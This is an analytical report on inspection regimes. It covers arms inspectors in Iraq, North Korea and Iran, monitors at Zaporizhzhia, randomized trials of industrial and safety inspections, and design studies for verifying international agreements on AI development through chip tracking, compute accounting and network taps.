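By the time Kamel defected, Iraq had few weapons left to hide. In 1991, on his advice, it had declared only what it thought foreigners already knew and secretly destroyed most of the rest. Its officials kept too few records to prove the destruction later.

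Suppose a state made 1,000 shells, fired 600 in a war and blew up the other 400 in the desert without keeping records. Inspectors dig up the remains of 250. They would find the same evidence if the state had hidden the missing 150.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes the trap this created. New admissions made sanctions relief less likely because they proved that earlier declarations had been false, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Western analysts initially took the chicken-farm documents as evidence that Iraq was good at hiding things. The CIA later concluded that the documents were a genuine attempt to come clean.

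Saddam also had less control over his officials than outsiders assumed. Braut-Hegghammer found that when Saddam ordered full cooperation before the 2003 war, ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to obey. Some people hid documents at home, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall.

Pauly thinks this account puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. He argues that Iraq stopped making concessions because it came to believe that nothing would end the sanctions. Iraq had good reason to believe this. In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, later said it would have been politically impossible for American leaders to lift the sanctions.

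In the earlier deterrence example, a host gained 4 by cheating and lost 6 if caught, so it complied once the chance of detection reached 40%. Suppose the 6 is the value of sanctions relief, and a host that seems to comply gets relief only one time in four. Its expected loss from being caught falls to 1.5, and the chance of detection must reach 73% for it to comply, but permanent inspectors could provide only 70%.

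### Spies, withdrawal and return

In October 1997 Iraq accused American inspectors of spying and expelled most of them, and the UN withdrew the rest in protest. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. According to *The Icarus Trap* in War on the Rocks, Saddam had reasonable grounds for believing that Washington wanted to overthrow him and that the inspectors threatened his security.

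Secrets also leaked to Iraq. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA until 1997, wrote that leaks from inspection teams warned the Iraqis, and that most searches without specific intelligence would be meaningless. In theory a third party can protect a host from its rival's spies, but UNSCOM was poorly placed to do so because it relied on governments, especially the US government, for staff and intelligence.

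Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, agreed to resume in November under threat of attack, and soon began obstructing UNSCOM again. In reports on 15 December covering the same month, the IAEA said that it had received the cooperation it needed, while UNSCOM said that Iraq had prevented any progress on disarmament. Inspectors began leaving that night, and the next day the United States and Britain started 70 hours of air strikes.

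Strictly speaking, Iraq didn't expel the inspectors in December 1998, but it refused to let them back for nearly four years. Koch and colleagues judge the bombing counterproductive. It damaged Iraq's missile programme, but its effect on any other banned weapons was unclear, and it ended the inspections it was meant to enforce.

Many governments feared that Iraq was rearming in the inspectors' absence. Braut-Hegghammer found records of Iraqi scientists proposing new weapons work and officials rejecting the proposals because the work would break UN resolutions. Foreign governments couldn't see those records, and they no longer had inspectors in Iraq who might have noticed that little rearmament was happening.

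Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, with an American invasion looming. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, found some undeclared chemical rockets and two types of missile that had flown beyond the permitted range. It still had questions about anthrax and the nerve agent VX. The IAEA found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell played intercepted Iraqi conversations to the Security Council as evidence of a cover-up. They included orders to clean a site before inspectors arrived. War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War’s Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* explains that Iraqi officials were in fact worried that residue from a long-dead programme would produce a false positive. The intercepts were genuine, but the listeners lacked the context to interpret them.

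The inspectors left on 18 March 2003, and the invasion began two days later. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also found that Saddam wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended. The inspectors had been closer to the truth than the governments that overruled them, though sanctions and the threat of force may have restrained Saddam as much as inspections did.

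### North Korea: a discrepancy and two expulsions

IAEA inspectors began work in North Korea in 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium at its Yongbyon nuclear centre in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant and sent the samples to laboratories.

Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again. The new americium amounts to about 5% of the remaining plutonium-241 after one year and about 16% after three, so the ratio shows when the separation took place. The samples from Yongbyon pointed to at least three separations between 1989 and 1991. North Korea had therefore made more plutonium than it declared, but the samples couldn't show how much.

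American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste, which might have settled the question of past production. Only people inside the plant could have collected the samples, but it took satellites to find these other sites. The IAEA demanded access to them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the remaining evidence of past production.

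Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for the next eight years, watching the idle plants and about 8,000 spent fuel rods. The freeze held there, but the inspectors had no right to search the rest of the country, where North Korea was seeking to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb.

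The United States confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002, and the fuel oil deliveries stopped soon afterwards. In December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out. It then extracted the plutonium from the rods and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

The expulsion gave other governments almost four years' warning of that test. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. The United States was about to invade Iraq, China opposed sanctions, and North Korea could have shelled Seoul in response to an attack.

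Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 under another agreement. North Korea expelled them again in April 2009, after the Security Council condemned its rocket launch, and tested a second bomb within six weeks. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. It had fitted out the hall after the inspectors left, and satellites hadn't revealed what was inside.

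### Iran: losing access in stages

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers limited uranium enrichment to 3.67%, far below the 90% or so used in bombs. It also let the IAEA monitor more than ordinary safeguards did, with daily access to the main enrichment plant at Natanz and cameras in the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year.

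Iran reduced the extra monitoring in stages. In February 2021 it stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from the extra cameras. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised it over uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 of the cameras. Ordinary inspections continued, so the agency could still measure uranium at the enrichment plants, but it no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran was making.

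Those ordinary visits still mattered. In January 2023 inspectors made an unannounced visit to Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and found that Iran had changed how it connected two groups of centrifuges without telling the agency. Samples from the plant contained uranium particles enriched to almost 84%, which Iran called an unintended fluctuation. Later that year Iran showed that a host can weaken an inspection team without expelling it, by barring several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

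On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there the next day. Israel attacked Iran before the inspection, and the United States later joined the strikes. Libnanews reports that the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

The agency estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran has since been able to verify where it is. The canisters are small enough to move by car, and satellites can't count them inside a tunnel.

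Inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025, according to the IAEA (2025), but a second war began on 28 February 2026. In September 2026 they visited the Bushehr power plant but had no access anywhere else, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November the agency reported that it could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material.

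Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has said that inspectors may not visit the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's other conditions are met. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports this, and also reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the sites. Grossi's statement is some reassurance about the sites but does not address the missing uranium.

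The refusal is hard to interpret. A state secretly building a bomb would keep inspectors out, but so might one that feared their reports would guide the next air strike. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Najafi (2025) blamed the attacks for the situation. One would expect that position from Iran's envoy, but the strikes did interrupt ongoing inspections.

### Zaporizhzhia: witnesses in a war

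Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest nuclear power station in Europe, in March 2022. The IAEA has kept a small team there since September 2022 to monitor safety and help prevent an accident. All six reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling, and the cooling pumps need electricity. If the last power line fails, the plant depends on diesel generators.

The team has been useful as a witness. In July 2023 Ukraine said that Russian forces had placed objects resembling explosives on the reactor roofs. The inspectors asked to look, waited about a month for permission, and found no such objects on the two units they could check. Satellite images alone could not have established what was on the roofs, but the delay left time to remove anything that had been there. The team also reported mines between the plant's inner and outer fences.

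Attacks on the Zaporizhzhia plant's power supply have become more damaging, when they should have become less common if witnesses restrain armies. The plant lost all outside power 12 times in the almost four years to mid-December 2025, according to the IAEA's *Update 333*. It then did so another 16 times in less than a year, with the 28th loss on 25 November 2026, according to Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026).

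Despite these figures, the team may have limited the harm from the fighting. Some outages began with damage to the grid far from the plant, where the team wasn't present. There has been no major release of radiation, but that is largely because the reactors were shut down and people have kept the generators running.

The IAEA has had more success in getting damage repaired. Arms Control Association's *Russia, Ukraine Agree to Repairs at Zaporizhzhia* (2025) describes how the plant went four weeks without outside power in autumn 2025, until the agency arranged a local ceasefire for repairs. By October 2026 there had been eight such ceasefires. The Insider's *На Запорожской АЭС не хватает дизеля для аварийных генераторов* (2026) reports that within weeks of the eighth, fighting destroyed the equipment repaired under it. Both armies would suffer from a nuclear accident, so they have a reason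 to allow repairs, but evidently not a strong enough one to stop fighting near the power lines.

The agency also doesn't say who carried out the attacks. In Javan Online's *توجیه گروسی در خصوص عدم محکومیت حملات اوکراین به نیروگاه زاپروژیه* (2026), Grossi explains that its mandate is technical and that it must be able to verify independently what it says. His caution is understandable, since inspectors who see a crater often can't tell who fired the shell. The agency also needs both sides' cooperation to get its staff in and out. But if nobody names the attacker, neither army risks much by attacking while inspectors are present.

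The inspectors themselves are in danger. A drone badly damaged one of their vehicles in December 2024, and two months later the IAEA had to cancel a planned change of team (IAEA, 2025). TASS's *IAEA chief highlights risks posed by ongoing shelling of Zaporozhye NPP* quotes Grossi's November 2026 warning about deaths and injuries among plant workers.

### What expulsion cost the hosts

A host that expels inspectors alerts others and may face consequences. But if those consequences are minor, monitoring lasts only as long as the host wants it. The record gives some support to both views.

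| Case | How access ended or shrank | What other governments did | What the host was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1998 | Iraq obstructed inspectors; the UN withdrew them | Bombed for 70 hours and kept sanctions; invaded in 2003 | No major weapons programme |
| North Korea, 2002 | Expulsion | Referred it to the Security Council, which imposed no sanctions until 2006 | Extracting plutonium for bombs |
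| North Korea, 2009 | Expulsion | Tightened sanctions after a nuclear test | Preparing a test; building an enrichment plant |
| Iran, 2022 | Removal of 27 cameras | Criticised Iran at the IAEA | Enriching uranium to 60% |
| Iran, since June 2025 | Refusal of access after attacks | Referred it to the Security Council in 2026 | Unknown |

Other governments noticed every one of these changes almost immediately, so changes in access did work as a warning. But they were a poor guide to what the host was doing. North Korea was making bombs after 2002, whereas Iraq wasn't after 1998, yet the United States invaded Iraq. Governments' responses depended on what they already believed and what action they could risk, as well as on what inspectors had told them.

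These hosts also had less to lose by expelling inspectors, because they had already lost much of the expected reward for cooperating. North Korea expelled inspectors after its fuel oil deliveries had stopped, and Saddam expected sanctions with or without inspectors. A penalty for expulsion works best while the host still has something to lose, such as trade, fuel or a licence. It also needs to cover partial restrictions, since an AI company could reject particular evaluators or delay their access to its systems without formally expelling anyone.

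International bodies find it especially hard to impose such penalties because their members disagree. France and Russia wanted to reward Iraq's partial compliance, while the United States and Britain did not. When the Security Council created UNMOVIC in 1999, China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. Of the four cases that Koch and colleagues studied, only the Krasnoyarsk radar dispute, in which a single government pressed a single demand for years, ended in peaceful compliance. The study covered only broken agreements, so it can't show how often inspections prevent violations.

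Koch and colleagues suggest giving inspectors armed escorts in countries that have lost a war, and they consider the threat of force the most effective inducement for unwilling hosts. Iraq's readmission of inspectors in 2002 supports their view of threats, but the United States invaded four months later, while the inspectors were still asking for more time. Iran now says it wants a permanent end to the war before inspectors return to its damaged sites. A threat can persuade a host to admit inspectors only if the host believes that doing so will prevent an attack.

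## Field trials and natural experiments with inspectors in industry

Regulators who oversee thousands of factories can choose at random which ones get inspectors, something no one did with Iraq or North Korea. Some regulators have let researchers study the results. In other cases, inspectors came or went for reasons that had little to do with how the companies were behaving, which is nearly as useful for measuring the effect of inspection.

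### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollution in waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Factories and auditors both said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the samples.

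Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed these arrangements for a random half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned auditors by lot and paid them from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Control factories, which kept the old system, reported paying 24,000 rupees on average. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

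Near the end of the trial, the engineers also back-checked some control factories without warning the auditors. For soot and dust in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of control factories as within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings in the control group falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut this share by about 80%, to roughly one reading in 20.

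Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories that were not their clients, so the result can't be due to better auditors joining the trial. Officially, auditors had been visiting factories for over a decade, but their visits were of little use to the regulator while their income depended on the factories.

The factories in the treatment group also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary. The improvement was mostly in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control factories made the estimate larger, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

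The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time when a factory exceeded the limit by less than half, but more than 70% of the time when it exceeded the limit more than tenfold. Honest auditors raised the chance of detection for every violator, but only those facing a serious penalty seem to have responded.

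Duflo and her colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the treatment group became eligible at the same time. Around 30% of factories filed no audit in a given year. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and her colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

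The trial offers some support for remote monitoring, although it didn't test any. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its filters for the day. A sensor that transmitted readings continuously would make this harder, and its readings wouldn't be influenced by an auditor's hope of winning next year's contract. But someone would have to install and calibrate the sensor, and if the factory paid that person directly, the same conflict of interest could return.

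### More visits

Alongside the audit trial, the same team tested whether the regulator's own inspectors would achieve more by visiting more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers think the extra inspectors mostly went to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. In simulations based on the trial, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That ratio is less certain than the trial's direct result because it depends on a model of how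 the regulator chooses.

This is consistent with the inspection games, because an inspector can keep the timing of her visits secret and still go most often to the places she suspects. It also means that trials of random visits probably understate what well-informed inspectors can achieve. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator knew little about how much each factory was polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Remote sensors could help by showing inspectors where to go, as satellite photographs did in North Korea.

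Workplace safety inspections have had clearer effects. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the uninspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The plausible range for the reduction in injury rates was wide, from about 2% to 18%.

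The same three researchers then studied a larger programme run by the federal safety agency, OSHA, which used a lottery to choose among workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. The lottery matters because a workplace can have a high rate after one unlucky year, and would then probably improve without an inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises results from 13,251 workplaces. Serious injuries fell by 3% at the workplaces the lottery chose, over the year of inspection and the next three. Only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and the estimated fall at those was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per workplace. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, calls this highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence, because the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

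The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a larger effect: each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The 4% estimate covers a shorter period and does not adjust for OSHA's later inspections of 24% of the unchosen workplaces, which would make inspections look less effective than they were. Together, the estimates suggest that an inspection prevents between a few per cent and a tenth of serious injuries. The 2023 paper also finds that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many.

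These inspections cost OSHA about $3,400 each, and neither the Californian nor the federal study found any harm to the companies' sales, employment or survival. Employers often fear that inspectors will damage their business, much as governments fear that inspectors will expose their secrets. A safety inspector mostly looks at things like machine guards and blocked exits, which are of little value to competitors. An evaluator with access to an unreleased AI model sees much more valuable secrets, so these studies are weak evidence that such access wouldn't harm an AI company.

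Workplace safety inspections give little support to the case for remote monitoring. A regulator can track injuries remotely through employers' reports, but an employer may have an incentive to leave some out. Cameras could spot some hazards, but they would also record workers all day. An inspector on site can ask workers what happens when she isn't there.

### When the examiners left

Removing inspectors also tests what they contribute. In the 1980s the Federal Home Loan Bank system supervised American thrifts, which took savings deposits and traditionally made home loans. In 1983 the office covering Texas, Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and New Mexico moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff chose not to move, and the office took until the mid-1980s to rebuild.

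*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compared thrifts in the district, where examiners had become scarce, with thrifts elsewhere. The district's thrifts grew faster and put more money into risky property loans. More of them later failed, and their failures cost more.

The shortage of examiners remains a convincing part of the explanation for Texas's troubles, because the rush into risky loans began while examiners were scarce and before oil prices collapsed in 1986. Other causes also mattered. The oil collapse brought down many lenders in the state, including commercial banks that other agencies supervised, and Texas had unusually loose rules for the thrifts it chartered.

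The thrifts continued to file financial reports throughout. A thrift could report a loan at full value even if the building securing it was half finished and had no tenants, but an examiner with the loan file could discover this. The episode therefore supports on-site examination over remote reporting. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the office had also lost staff who would have read the reports and ordered thrifts to change course.

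### Instruments against people

The best evidence for replacing people with instruments comes from air-pollution monitoring in China. Local officials there used to control the air-quality figures their cities reported, and their careers could suffer if the air was bad. From 2012 the central government introduced automatic monitors that sent readings straight to Beijing. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) examined 654 before-and-after comparisons around the days when monitoring became automatic. Reported concentrations of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

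Satellite measurements showed no matching jump in pollution, so the officials had been underreporting it. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after the change, which suggests that residents had been underestimating the danger.

This result strongly favours remote monitoring over monitoring by people who benefit from a low reading, but a neutral inspector might have done as well as the machine. The new monitors also needed protection from tampering on site. Officials in Xi'an blocked the intakes of some monitors with cotton to lower the readings, and a court jailed them in 2017. Direct transmission prevented them from altering the figures afterwards, but Beijing couldn't tell from the data that the intakes were blocked.

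Instruments can also be predictable. Many American air monitors run only once every six days, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. Using satellite data, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that the haze around these monitors was about 1.6% worse on unmonitored days, and that the difference was greater when a city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments were helping to time the reductions.

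The average effect is small. If pollution is 1.6% worse on five days out of six, a monitor that runs on the sixth understates the true average by only about 1.3%. But the polluters could not stop and start most of a city's emissions, such as those from cars. An inspector who comes every sixth day has the same weakness as the monitor, and a single host that can pause a forbidden activity whenever it expects a visit could hide much more. Zou's result favours satellites, whose data revealed the problem, and continuous monitoring generally.

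### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting inspectors permanently to power plants in the late 1970s, and extended the practice after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. A site usually has at least two. They walk through the plant, watch tests, sit in on meetings and read workers' fault reports. Specialists from a regional office visit to examine subjects the resident inspectors don't know well enough.

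Federal regulations give the residents much stronger rights than the Americans had at Votkinsk. A plant must let them in immediately, on the same terms as its regular employees, subject to security and radiation rules. It must also give them a rent-free office. Its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. This access is very close to the employee-level access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, except that a nuclear plant can't withdraw it.

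The NRC also tries to keep its resident inspectors from becoming too close to the plants they inspect. They normally stay no more than seven years at one site, and they can't own shares in the companies they regulate. Fees from those companies fund most of the NRC's budget, but the companies don't choose the inspectors or set their salaries. Gujarat's reform relied on a similar separation. Whether the host provides the money matters less than whether it can use the money to reward a favourable report, which is also relevant to how AI evaluators should be funded.

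It's hard to say how much resident inspectors improve safety, because every operating nuclear plant in the United States has them. The industry's safety record has improved a great deal since 1979, but so have training, equipment and the sharing of information between plants.

Resident inspectors can miss things. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the high-pressure water. The leak had gone on for years, and NRC inspectors had known about some of its symptoms, including deposits that kept clogging air filters, but hadn't connected them with damage to the lid. An NRC task force later concluded that the agency, the plant and the wider industry had failed to follow up on warnings.

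Distance from the plant didn't protect NRC officials from pressure either. The agency's staff had wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but headquarters let it run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare the company expense had heavily influenced this decision. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected that conclusion and said the decision was sound on safety grounds. If the inspector general was right, a rule about rotating resident inspectors would not have prevented the problem, because the officials influenced were at headquarters.

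The failure was mostly one of interpretation. Workers had already seen rust-coloured deposits on the lid, so more data might not have helped. Sensors might still have done better than people in this case, since a camera under the insulation could have shown the corrosion. The plant later installed better leak detection.

### Examiners inside banks

Federal examiners also work full-time inside the largest American banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why the New York Fed's supervisors hadn't done more to prevent it. Beim's 2009 report, based on staff interviews, described supervisors who were afraid to speak up and softened their findings until everyone agreed. It also described some as too deferential to the banks. One employee told Beim they had seen regulatory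 capture set in within three weeks on the job.

The report is credible about the culture because Dudley could have chosen a gentler critic and the staff had little to gain by exaggerating their own timidity. It is weaker evidence that working inside the banks caused that culture, because Beim had no comparison group of off-site examiners, and officials with no on-site role also failed to see the crisis coming.

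Two years later the New York Fed hired a lawyer, Carmen Segarra, to examine legal and compliance matters at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months. She had secretly recorded around 46 hours of conversations, and in 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts. In one, the New York Fed's senior examiner at Goldman called a deal with the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". His team then asked Goldman fairly mild questions about it.

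The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations and said it had dismissed her for poor performance. Goldman said it did have policies on conflicts of interest. A federal court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds that didn't settle whose account was right. At a Senate hearing in November 2014, Dudley denied that his examiners were captured and said his role was more like a fire warden's than a police officer's. A bank may tell a supervisor about a problem sooner if it doesn't expect punishment, which supports Dudley's view. But a supervisor who sees herself as a fire warden also has a reason to avoid confrontation, and critics heard that avoidance on the recordings.

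The recordings are first-hand evidence of how these examiners talked, but they cover one team at one bank, and Segarra chose when to record and journalists chose what to broadcast. A failure at Wells Fargo is harder to dispute, because the regulator admitted that its on-site examiners hadn't acted properly on what they learned. To meet sales targets, employees there had opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission. A 2017 review by the regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, found that by early 2010, more than six years before the public scandal, examiners had known of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices and hadn't properly followed them up.

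### Familiarity and rotation

Rotating inspectors is the usual remedy for capture, and restaurant inspections provide some evidence that it helps. Jin and Lee's *A Tale of Repetition* studied inspections in Florida between 2003 and 2010. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported roughly 13% to 18% more violations than those making a second visit, and the difference was greater when the previous inspector had been there many times. This was partly because inspectors vary in strictness and partly because new inspectors noticed things that returning ones missed. Inspectors may therefore become less useful on repeat visits even if no one befriends or bribes them.

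Gujarat's experience shows that rotating auditors isn't enough to prevent false readings. The state's old rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same factory more than three years in a row, capped the number of audits per team, and threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their licence. These rules failed because, although rotation can break up a friendship between an auditor and a factory, an auditor who lost one factory to the three-year rule still needed a reputation for leniency to attract the next.

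Rotation also has a drawback. A nuclear plant or a large bank takes much longer to learn than a restaurant, and a newcomer may depend on the host's staff to explain it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's affairs takes a lot of work. A short term is easier to justify if someone else rechecks the inspector's findings. Back-checks can expose a biased auditor in her first month, whereas a seven-year term limit doesn't remove her until the term ends.

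The best arrangement for an evaluator inside an AI company might be a fairly long posting with occasional unannounced checks by a different organisation. No study has tested this. The second organisation would need access to the same secrets, which would worsen the trade-off between transparency and security.

### A state behind the inspector

Almost all these inspectors worked for or reported to a state with power over the host. In the year before the Gujarat trial, the regulator cut off utilities at least once at about 10% of the factories in the study. Under a 1978 Supreme Court decision, American employers can insist that a safety inspector get a warrant, but they can't turn away an inspector who has one, whereas a country can turn inspectors away, as Iraq and North Korea did.

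Regulators also have penalties between a warning and closure, such as fining a factory, ordering repairs or restricting a bank's growth, and they can increase these penalties if nothing changes. Governments seldom have such graduated penalties for a rival that breaks a treaty, so the reductions in injuries and pollution probably overstate what the same inspectors could achieve under an arms agreement.

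The state can also punish people for deceiving inspectors. The owner of Davis-Besse paid an NRC fine of $5.45 million and then $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the agency, and juries convicted two former plant engineers of concealing information from it. Iraqi officials who lied to UN inspectors faced no such prosecution, and their own government was more likely to punish them for telling the truth than for lying. A manager who lies to a private evaluator inside an AI company may break a contract or lose his job, but unless a law makes the lie an offence, he has much less reason to be truthful than he would with a government inspector who had the same on-site access.

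## Design studies for verifying AI agreements between states

No treaty yet gives one country the right to inspect another's AI data centres, so researchers have designed inspections only on paper. Their studies are engineering and policy analyses, and nobody has tested these schemes against a government determined to defeat them.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large AI projects, though engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools needed. They drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, and released the study as a RAND working paper before formal peer review.

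### What monitors would have to check

Developers create an AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for months to produce the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the finished model to answer questions or do tasks is called inference. An agreement might cap the computation used in training, require safety tests before a wide release, or restrict military models. To check compliance with any of these rules, monitors would need to find out which models, data and code the chips had processed.

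Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. The host declares where its large groups of chips are and what they have been doing. Monitors then check that the declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that the declared chips did no other large jobs, and that the host has no large groups of chips it didn't declare. A host that wants to cheat will target the weakest check. If monitors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, the host will hide a data centre, so the scheme's real detection rate is 20%.

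Monitors without on-site access can do little except look for hidden data centres. A large data centre needs a lot of electricity and cooling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips need about 130 megawatts. But satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre holds AI chips or ordinary servers, let alone whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Arms control monitors faced a similar problem with warheads, which are hidden under a missile's nose cone.

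Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so monitors could register each new chip there and follow it to its data centre. Older chips would be harder to track, because millions are already in use and, as far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has kept a central record.

Once monitors know where the chips are, they can account for the chips' time much as the IAEA accounts for uranium. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which could run for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If monitors can confirm what the chips were doing for 6.9 million of those hours, 300,000 remain unexplained. That isn't enough for a banned training run that needs a million chip-hours, but four such months would leave 1.2 million unexplained, which is enough. The gap may have an innocent cause, as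 with uranium stuck in the pipes, so the method's reliability depends on how accurately monitors can measure chip use.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, network taps and sensors outside the chips. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies. In its full form, each layer could perform all four checks by itself.

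If three verification layers each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and worked independently, together they would have an 87.5% chance. The combined chance would be lower if one deception could defeat several layers at once. Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent, but only tests could confirm that.

Chips that report their own activity and location would give monitors the clearest information. A chip with the right security features could sign a certificate confirming which code and data produced a model, without disclosing either. It could also help to prove its location by answering signals from servers whose locations are known. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 km from the server.

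Neither method needs people at the site in normal operation, but both require monitors to trust the chip. Security researchers have repeatedly found flaws in similar features, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the ones in current AI chips would withstand an attack by a capable state. They estimate that replacing four million chips would cost about $120 billion. Unless the new chips were tamper-proof, inspectors would still have to examine a random sample.

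A network tap copies some of the data passing between chips so that monitors can check whether the traffic matches the declared work. Technicians would have to install the taps, and the host would have to leave the data unencrypted or share the key. The most thorough taps would also require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced networking hardware.

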